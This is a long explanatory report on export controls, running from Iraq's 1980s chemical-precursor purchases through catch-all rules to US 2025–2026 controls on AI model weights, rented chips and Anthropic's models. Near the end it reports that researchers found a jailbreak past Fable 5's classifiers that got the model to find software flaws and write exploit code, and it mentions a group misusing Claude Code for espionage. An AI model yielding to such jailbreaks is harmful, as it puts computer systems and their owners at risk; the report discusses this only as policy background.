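Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink, textile printing and photographic developer. It can also be converted in one chemical step into mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. In 1983 a Belgian plant owned by the American company Phillips Petroleum shipped 500 tonnes of it to Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra*. A Dutch trading firm, KBS Holland, negotiated the sale and arranged the transport. Belgium did not require a licence. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* estimates that a ton of thiodiglycol yields at least a ton of mustard gas, so the shipment was enough to make at least 500 tonnes.

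Phillips refused an equally large order in 1984, after reports that Iraq was using mustard gas. A spokesman said the company knew that thiodiglycol could be made into mustard gas but had seen no reason to suspect the earlier order, and that nobody had shown that it reached Iraq's military. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, considers it firmly established that KBS supplied chemicals that Iraq very probably turned into weapons. Critics thought the 1983 order was too large for routine chemical processing. The quantity was a warning sign, but no Belgian licensing rule required Phillips to act on it.

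Iraq bought equipment in the same way. The West German firm Karl Kolb acknowledged selling it four "pilot plants" for a complex near Samarra that was officially for making pesticides. One of the engineers argued that the plants could not be for poison gas because their components were ordinary and leaky. An American government consultant disagreed, and calculated from the company's own figures that the plants could produce at least 600 tons of nerve agent a year.

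The United Nations inspectors who later investigated Iraq's weapons traced more than 200 foreign suppliers. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, about 95 per cent of the precursors, the chemicals Iraq used to make poison gas, came from abroad. Some suppliers knew what Iraq was making, but many did not.

### Steel tubes and machine tools

Iraq also ordered parts for an enormous gun. In June 1988 the English engineering firm Walter Somers asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed licences to send metal tubes to Space Research Corporation, gun designer Gerald Bull's company in Belgium. In July another firm, Sheffield Forgemasters, asked about tubes for Iraq, supposedly for making polyethylene. The department decided that neither firm needed a licence. In April 1990 customs officers at the port of Teesport detained eight of the tubes, and Ministry of Defence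 experts concluded that they were parts of a gun bigger than any previously known. An opposition spokesman claimed in Parliament that 44 others had already left (Hansard, 1990).

Iraq had disguised the orders by giving them the number of a real petrochemical project. But an MP told Parliament that he had contacted officials on Walter Somers's behalf more than two years earlier, offering to have the company withdraw from the contract or help them trace it. Walter Somers also reported that someone had approached it about aiming equipment, which a petrochemical plant would be unlikely to need. According to Hansard, officials told the company it would not get a licence for such equipment.

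The Matrix Churchill affair concerned machine tools that could make either civil or military parts. An Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, an English toolmaker, in 1987. The firm then supplied Iraq with machines for making shell fuses and parts for rocket launchers. Officials had licensed these exports because the applications stated a civil use. The trade minister told Parliament that exporters had to give the precise purpose of their goods, and that false information could lead to wrong decisions (Hansard).

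Customs prosecuted three of the company's directors. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) describes the prosecution's main argument, which lawyers called the "package theory". Under this theory, the machines, tooling and computer programs in each contract were together specially designed for military production, even if the machines alone were ordinary. If that argument failed, prosecutors planned to rely on the specialised tooling and programs. In November 1992 the former minister Alan Clark accepted under questioning that toolmakers might have inferred from a meeting with him that they need not state the machines' true use. The prosecution dropped the case and the judge directed the jury to acquit, so the court never settled either argument.

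The government had also received blueprints in 1989 from one of the defendants, Paul Henderson, who had been an intelligence source, but nobody connected them with the rocket project. An official inquiry by Sir Richard Scott later found that from 1988 junior ministers had relaxed the guidelines on exports to Iraq. According to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*, they told neither Parliament nor the customs service.

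Of these cases, only the thiodiglycol sale clearly went through because an item was missing from a list. Britain already required licences for gun parts and the machine tools, but its officials either did not know their true purpose or failed to act on what the government knew. A catch-all control can cover items missing from a list, but it depends on the same information about purpose that was missing or ignored in Britain.

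### Listing the chemicals

Governments began by listing the specific goods that needed export licences. After UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war in 1984, several countries started licensing particular precursors, and the new Australia Group coordinated their rules. In March 1991 the United States extended its licence requirement for all 50 of the group's precursors worldwide, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

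A list of controlled chemicals also needs rules for mixtures, or a drum of printing ink could require a licence. For thiodiglycol and many other precursors, the main American entry covers only mixtures that contain at least 30 per cent of the chemical by weight. A separate entry covers mixtures with between 10 and 30 per cent of certain precursors, including thiodiglycol. BIS requires a licence to send these mixtures to countries that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

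Suppose a company sells 1,000 kg of printing solution that contains 200 kg of thiodiglycol, or 20 per cent. Under these entries, it would need no licence to ship the solution to Brazil, which has joined the convention, but would need one for Egypt, which has not. Measuring by weight works better than the de minimis rule for American parts, which uses price, because weight directly measures how much of the dangerous ingredient the buyer receives.

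### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against poison gas. The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

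Under this definition, chlorine is lawful when a waterworks uses it but is a chemical weapon when loaded into an artillery shell, even though it appears on none of the convention's lists. The definition also covers chemicals that have not yet been invented. The lists, called schedules, mainly determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check.

The condition about quantities makes the criterion more practical than a pure test of intent. An inspector who finds 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol at a small ink factory can ask what it is for without having to prove the owner's intent. Quantity doesn't help distinguish between uses of AI models, because a single copy of the weights is enough for either a legitimate business or a weapons project.

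### The American catch-all

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush blocked a bill on export controls, and the following month he announced his own programme, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Besides controls on the 50 chemicals, it required licences for any export that might contribute to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons. It also introduced penalties for Americans who knowingly helped to spread missile technology or chemical weapons. The White House noted that the United States already had similar licence requirements for nuclear weapons, so Iraq prompted it to extend an existing idea.

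The rules are now in Part 744 of the EAR, which has separate sections for nuclear activities, missiles and drones, and chemical and biological weapons. The last of these, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, forbids exporters to send any item subject to the EAR without a licence if they know it will be used to design, make, store, install or repair such weapons. The ban applies in every country. For countries outside the Australia Group, it also covers whole plants for making certain precursors.

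None of the EAR's licence exceptions apply. Officials reviewing a licence application assess whether the item would make a "material contribution" to the weapons, and they must refuse if it would. They also consider the importing country's record and any guarantees against misuse. A box of office paper for a weapons laboratory could therefore need a licence, though the exporter might well get one.

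### What counts as knowledge

The EAR define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty. The government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard (Federal Register), but the current definition does not include it. A company that honestly overlooks an obvious clue may therefore, in principle, fall outside the definition.

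The Bureau of Industry and Security helps companies apply this standard by publishing examples of suspicious circumstances, or red flags, in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. Others include a customer who declines routine installation and a freight company named as the final destination. Newer red flags concern chips and AI, including a request to service an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use since it was exported. This covers products that become more dangerous after delivery, but it helps only if the owner comes back to the seller.

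An exporter that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. If it sees one, it has to ask about the use, the user or the destination. It can go ahead if the answers explain the problem. Otherwise it should drop the sale, or send the facts to BIS and wait for a decision. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat the unexplained red flag as knowledge.

BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they will use a product. Companies need a way to pass warnings to senior staff, because the law can treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm.

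BIS has recently used the wider definition more. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that rested on a company's awareness of a high probability, without proof that it actually knew. This makes it riskier for companies to ignore warning signs, but the definition still requires that some facts reached them.

### When the government knows more than the seller

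Intelligence agencies may know about a weapons programme when the seller does not, so BIS can tell a company that a particular export, or all exports of certain items to a certain customer, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of weapons use. Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. Anthropic received one about its models in June 2026.

For chemical and biological weapons, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice. The notice may be oral at first, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. BIS can also inform everyone at once by changing the regulations. A company that has received no notice must still obey the ordinary rule about knowledge.

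This mechanism works quickly and does not require BIS to publish its evidence. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the buyer can turn to a competitor that sells the same product unless BIS also writes to that competitor or changes the regulations.

### The European version

The EU's general catch-all is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821. Besides weapons of mass destruction, it covers military use in countries under an arms embargo. EU Monitor's text defines military use to include building an item into a weapon or using it to produce, test or maintain weapons, which could cover machine tools like Matrix Churchill's. The article also covers parts for military goods exported from the EU without permission, so that the owner of a smuggled weapon cannot freely buy spares.

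An American exporter that knows of a forbidden use needs a licence immediately, whereas a European exporter that is "aware" of one must report it to the authorities, who decide whether a licence is needed. The regulation does not define "aware", while the EAR define knowledge in some detail. In member states that have adopted the optional stricter rule, an exporter needs a licence as soon as it has "grounds for suspecting" such a use.

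Suppose a company sells twenty ordinary steel pumps, which are on no control list, to a foreign trading firm. The buyer says the pumps are for a fertiliser plant. What the company must do depends on what it learns and where it is based. The table applies the Dutch and Swedish rules of 2022 to this sale.

| What the seller learns | American seller | Swedish seller | Dutch seller |
|---|---|---|---|
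| Nothing unusual | Can ship | Can ship | Can ship |
| The buyer declines installation, and a freight company is the final destination | Must ask questions, and should withdraw or consult BIS if doubts remain | Needs no licence on suspicion alone | Needs a licence if the facts give grounds for suspecting a weapons use |
| The buyer's engineer says that the plant will make nerve agent | Needs a licence | Must notify the authority, which decides | Needs a licence and must notify the authority |
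| The authorities warn that the pumps may be for nerve agent | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

If the fertiliser plant is genuine but its owner later passes the pumps to a weapons factory, the seller has broken none of these rules. Iraq's biological weapons programme got much of its production equipment this way, from civilian facilities that had bought it for legitimate work.

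### Have the controls worked?

Iraq provides the best evidence that licensing can obstruct a weapons programme. Before 1984, it "faced no obstacles whatsoever" to buying what it needed, according to the Wilson Center's *We Attacked Them with Chemical Weapons*. UNMOVIC found that by the late 1980s Iraq's chemical programme was short of precursors and equipment, its biological programme had failed to buy large fermenters, and its missile projects had slowed.

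The controls made Iraq's purchases slower and more expensive but did not stop them. Iraq adapted by buying through brokers and front companies, stockpiling goods and turning to countries with weaker rules. It obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors through such networks, including several hundred tonnes on a false certificate naming another end user. The American firm Alcolac agreed to plead guilty to illegally exporting hundreds of tons of thiodiglycol, which prosecutors believed had reached Iraq and Iran (Time). Shipments of the chemical went through Greece, Pakistan and Singapore.

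These results mostly concern listed chemicals and equipment, so they provide little evidence about catch-all controls. The UN had embargoed nearly all trade with Iraq before the American rules of 1991 took effect.

Russia's war in Ukraine has been a harder test of catch-all controls. Since 2022, investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones have found many Western-branded microchips, including common types also used in household and industrial products. A chip maker may sell such parts by the million to distributors, who sell them to other traders, so it often cannot tell where they will end up. The United States and its allies responded partly by publishing lists of the parts Russia most wanted, identified by customs code, and restricting their export to Russia whatever the stated use. They evidently did not want to rely on sellers' knowledge for cheap goods that change hands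 many times. Catch-all controls may still have had some effect, since some of the chips may have reached Russia before the invasion and nobody knows how many more it would have bought without the controls.

### Sellers' knowledge and national differences

Critics have long complained that a catch-all puts too great a burden on the seller. A part-owner of WET, a German trading firm that sold Iraq chemicals and equipment, told The Christian Science Monitor that a supplier can never know how a customer will use an item. Karl Kolb's managing director said Germany's broad rules on chemical plants would make it illegal to export a coffee cup, since someone could mix chemicals in it.

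Both men had obvious reasons to say this. The American rule addresses the second complaint fairly well, because it applies only if the exporter knows of a weapons use or BIS gives notice. The complaint about knowledge is stronger. A large manufacturer with a reputation to protect may investigate a strange order, as Phillips perhaps did in 1984, but a small trader can avoid asking questions and close down if investigators appear. WET operated from a four-room office and had almost stopped trading by late 1988. Rules against wilful ignorance help only if the authorities can find the trader and prove what it avoided learning.

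Differences between national rules are easier to document. The *Information Note* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) lists which member states had adopted the stricter rule under Article 4, in which suspicion alone triggers a licence requirement. Seven of the 27 had done so, including the Netherlands, Austria and Finland. Belgium had adopted it only in Flanders and Wallonia, and the other 19 states, including Germany and France, had not. The list does not show how actively each country enforces its rules, but the differences give a buyer a reason to prefer a seller in a country without the stricter rule. Iraq's move towards countries with weaker controls shows that determined buyers look for such differences.

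### Do catch-alls already cover AI?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that they do. Part 744 covers any software or technology subject to the EAR, so BIS does not need a technical definition of a dangerous model. In CSET's example, a foreign company plans to send an American model to someone who might use it to develop a missile. BIS could inform the company that it needs a licence, and would probably refuse one.

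CSET also points to the rules that bar Americans and American companies from supporting such weapons projects, even when the model they use is foreign or published. Support includes any service that assists the project. CSET argues that these rules avoid the free-speech problem that the encryption rules had, because they restrict a person's activities rather than publication. BIS extended the rules to cover support for foreign military intelligence in 2021, and in December 2022 Congress authorized BIS to cover support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service.

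CSET acknowledges that the rules do not cover weapons work that nobody knows about, foreigners abroad using items outside American jurisdiction, or activities wholly inside the United States that involve no foreigners. CSET is right that existing law covers a good deal, especially when a company sends unpublished weights to an identifiable customer. But the original catch-alls concern only nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, so they do not cover an agent that breaks into a bank's network unless the break-in serves one of those weapons programmes. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy* lists newer sections of Part 744 on military, military-intelligence and advanced chip uses, which could cover an agent used by a hostile army but not one used by an ordinary criminal.

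The gap is larger for open-weight models. Published weights are generally outside the EAR, and a developer that releases them to everyone has no particular customer to ask about. The only person who knows how the model will be used may be whoever later adds the scaffold. If that person is a foreigner working abroad, neither the rules on items nor those on Americans' activities would normally apply.

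## US controls on model weights and on remote computing, 2023 to 2026

Catch-all controls depend on someone knowing how an AI model will be used. From 2023, American officials looked for something they could control without that knowledge. They first asked developers to report how much computing they used to train a model, then tried to license exports of the model's weights. By late 2026 they had dropped the weights rule and were restricting the chips that models run on.

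### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

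The missile regime's rule on trading range for payload is similar, because it also takes account of what a buyer could do after delivery. The most obvious way to modify a language model is further training, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. It is less clear whether adding a scaffold would count as a modification. A scaffold leaves the model unchanged but can greatly improve its performance at dangerous tasks, which is what the definition was mainly meant to address. The order did not mention scaffolds, but it called for developers to report tests of whether a model could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events.

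Nobody can apply a definition based on performance until a model exists and someone has tested it. The order therefore set a provisional threshold for reporting, which was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in training. A cluster of 25,000 such chips performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would reach the main threshold in

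10²⁶ / 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Few companies could afford a project of that size, and those that could would know in advance that they would exceed the threshold. The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests, but it did not restrict exports. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then BIS had put 10²⁶ into an export rule, and a similar threshold later appeared in China's draft export list.

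### What entry 4E091 covered

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and introduced the first US export control on AI models. In its introduction, BIS noted that models increasingly support agents that can act on digital and physical systems. BIS nevertheless chose to control the weights, because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, and because it feared that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

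The new list entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of models trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, parameters meant any value that a model learns in training. Operations included those in the main training and any later training. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose, counted, but collecting and selecting the training data did not.

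Under these definitions, adding a scaffold could never alter a model's status, because connecting a model to a command line does not change its weights and running a model is not training. Even if BIS had counted a running agent's operations, they would have made little difference. A model that uses 10¹² weights per token performs roughly 2 × 10¹² operations for each one, so an agent that processes 100 million tokens while attacking a simulated network would perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 500,000 such attempts.

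The operations used to train a model to use tools would have counted toward the entry's threshold of 10²⁶. But a model trained with fewer operations than that would have stayed outside the entry, however much a scaffold improved it.

### Open weights and a moving threshold

BIS required no licence for published weights, in line with its usual treatment of published technology. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, closed-weight models had historically been more advanced, which limited how many of the strongest models this exemption left uncontrolled.

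The exclusion also covered most private models that a company derived from published ones. As ArentFox Schiff explains, a derived model lost the exclusion only if its further training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

The main threshold could rise too. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the rule, contains an exemption for closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. Developers could assess their own models against this standard or ask BIS to classify them.

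Suppose the most advanced published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that matching it would take the same number. The limit on further training would then be 5 × 10²⁵, and the entry would work as follows:

| Item | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|
| Closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | No |
| The same closed model in a powerful private scaffold | No |
| Closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
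| The published model in a powerful private scaffold | No |
| Private version of the published model with 10²⁵ further operations | No |
| Private version of the published model with 6 × 10²⁵ further operations | Yes |

Scaffolds might have mattered indirectly, because BIS compared models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If those benchmarks included agent tasks, a better scaffold could have raised the score of the best published model. That would have raised the threshold and released some closed models from control, which is the opposite of what a rule meant to address agents should do.

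### Who could receive controlled weights

The entry required a licence for every destination, but an exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, such as France, Japan and Taiwan. If the storage site met security standards, these companies could keep controlled weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. BIS would normally refuse licences to companies headquartered elsewhere, so a Brazilian company probably could not have stored the weights even in Paris.

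BIS also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the favoured countries. Without this waiver, an American developer could have needed a licence to let its own foreign engineers work on a model.

The security standards required operators to limit how fast data could leave through the interface that a scaffold uses to reach a model. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, operators could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months would take an average rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. These rules protected the weights from theft but did not restrict what a customer's scaffold could do with the model's replies.

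BIS imposed no new restrictions on using models over the internet. It regarded this access as an advantage, because people abroad could benefit from the best models without receiving the weights. A foreign customer could therefore also turn a controlled model into an agent without a licence under 4E091. Whether such use counts as an export became important in June 2026, when BIS acted against Anthropic's models.

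### Models trained abroad or on rented computers

The de minimis rule would not have covered a model trained abroad, because the weights contain no part of the American chips that produced them. BIS instead used a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made items because they were made using American technology. Under the rule for 4E091, closed weights trained in another country came under the EAR if the computers that produced them contained specified advanced chips and were subject to the EAR.

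Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the scope of this rule "breathtaking". Most advanced chips depend on some American software or technology, so the rule would have covered all but a few advanced closed models. Gibson Dunn also doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the American claim or accept it. A controlled model would have remained controlled after fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space.

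BIS added a warning for cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. A provider that helped to train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the favoured countries was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was required. Otherwise, BIS said, the provider might have aided and abetted an illegal export.

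ArentFox Schiff thought this could be a vast expansion of the EAR, because it might cover training inside the United States for the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. But the warning applied only to training. The guidelines for approved data centres expressly let them rent out computers for running models, and BIS promised not to prohibit this unless it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

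### Why BIS never enforced the rule

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

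Some of the most specific criticism concerned the caps on advanced chips. Most countries fell into a middle group, each with the same cap for 2025 to 2027, although companies that met strict security standards could receive more. ArentFox Schiff complained that India and the Solomon Islands would have had the same allocation. According to Gibson Dunn, the group also included some NATO and EU members, as well as Israel and Singapore.

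BIS separated these countries from its closest partners because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and officials did not think that governments in the middle group had adopted adequate safeguards. BIS also expected the caps to let companies there develop all but the most advanced models. Those arguments support a limit on large clusters, but not the same limit for countries of very different sizes.

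BIS had defended using training compute to control weights, calling it "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Its advantage over a catch-all control is that a developer can count operations without assessing its customers. The proxy works less well for agents, because the training count leaves out whatever a scaffold adds to performance. The rule would still have required review before the weights that took the most compute to train left the country.

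The unenforced rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, leaving companies unsure which parts were still valid. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of it, including 4E091. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign product rule for chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company with closed weights no longer has to check its training compute against 4E091, though catch-all controls and is-informed letters can still apply.

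### From buying chips to renting them

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries or Macau, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). But a company that could not buy the chips could rent time on chips owned by someone else.

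BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use American chips in a third country without receiving them.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, restricts this practice by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will consider each application on its merits, whereas it would have presumed denial for most foreign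 applications under 4E091.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

### How BIS measures significant computing

Computing becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, an exporter multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of

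1,000 × 16 = 16,000

The threshold is then equivalent to

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

BIS adds together the computing in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Norwegian operator wants to import chips of this type to serve one Chinese company:

| Planned use | Computing supplied | Licence under the new end-use control? |
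|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for developing AI models | 16,000,000 TPP | Yes |
| 500 chips for the same purpose | 8,000,000 TPP | No |
| 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12,800,000 TPP | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two unlinked sites | 6,400,000 TPP per site | No |
| 1,000 chips for an online shop's recommendations | 16,000,000 TPP | No |

The last case falls under an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can run agents and a company that rents out machines may not see what its customers do with them.

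The control continues after delivery. The Norwegian operator would need a licence to later move the 1,000 chips from recommendations to AI agents for the same customer. Morrison Foerster also describes the rule as a "see-through" provision, meaning that a covered chip remains controlled inside a larger foreign product, as with the QRS11 chip in Boeing's airliners. The de minimis rule does not exempt it.

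Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. A start-up in Norway would count as Chinese for this purpose if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Beijing. Data centres already supplying significant computing to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

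The Commerce Department has also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion, including through import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. This gives the United States some leverage over data centres it cannot inspect. Such leverage was less clear in the 2025 rule, which claimed control over models trained abroad.

### Does the rule cover running agents?

An agent needs computing power as well as model weights and a scaffold. The chips that supply this power are a natural thing to control because, unlike weights and scaffolds, they cannot be copied. Customers need them whatever scaffold or model they use, including an open-weight model that 4E091 would have exempted.

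The November rule is an end-use control because the same chips can go to the same Norwegian data centre without a licence if they serve other customers. Like the catch-all for chemical weapons, it depends on what the exporter knows about the intended use. It is narrower than a catch-all because it covers only chips on the control list and related items.

BIS wrote that the rule should keep companies from using large amounts of computing for "training or running of advanced SI models". (A presidential order now requires the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI.) The threshold does not distinguish between training and running models, so a company that only runs agents can trigger the licence requirement.

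The threshold is also low for a rule aimed at training the most advanced models. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 750 of the chips in the example would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP a year that most foreign buyers could receive without an individual licence under the 2025 rule. BIS had called that amount "well below" what the most advanced models needed for training.

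Even so, a company can run a great many agents without crossing it. Suppose each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, as it would for a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time. If the chips achieve only a tenth of their full speed, 750 of them can produce

750 × 10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 375,000 tokens a second

That is enough for 7,500 agents each writing 50 tokens a second, ignoring the time they spend reading. The rule could therefore limit a company that runs agents at very large scale, but it would hardly affect a small group that wanted to break into one network.

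Running agents is also easier to divide between sites than training a model. The chips that train a large model usually have to exchange results constantly, whereas two agents with separate tasks need no connection. A company could spread its agents across unlinked data centres, each below the threshold. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. A rule on foreign data centres has little effect on the use of those chips.

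Some customers pay for a model's answers without renting chips. BIS's phrase "direct or indirect access" might cover a Chinese company that bought answers on an enormous scale, but an ordinary customer would use far less computing than 750 chips provide. The group that misused Claude Code for espionage in 2025 was a customer of this kind, so a threshold on rented chips would probably not have stopped it.

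### Objections to the November rule

The government's main argument is that renting defeats the purpose of the existing controls, because a company that is refused a chip can still use the same chip remotely. BIS also says that advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These reasons justify some control on large-scale rentals, but they do not establish that 12,000,000 TPP is the right limit.

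One complaint is that BIS did not write the rule itself. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This does not make the rule wrong, but BIS's staff have to interpret it and have the most experience of how exporters respond.

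The rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers these claims "contestable". Operators who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to dispute any suggestion that they broke the law.

The rule may also be expensive for cloud companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had by 5 December counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead if BIS grants licences. Others could return in a different form, since Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest. Small, separate sites would be much less useful to a Chinese developer for training a model than for running agents.

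## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The rules on chips and weights hardly affect a customer who pays only for a model's answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control this use too by sending Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on a single company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but never to restrict access to a commercial AI model.

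### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

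Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter required a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person on American soil. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to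 comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, freed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The letter did not free Fable 5, so the licence requirement worked as follows:

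| User | From 12 June | From 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence officer in Russia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Canadian programmer using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence |
| Foreign employee of an approved organisation using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence |
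| US citizen in the United States | No licence, but both models were off | No licence, but only approved organisations had Mythos 5 |

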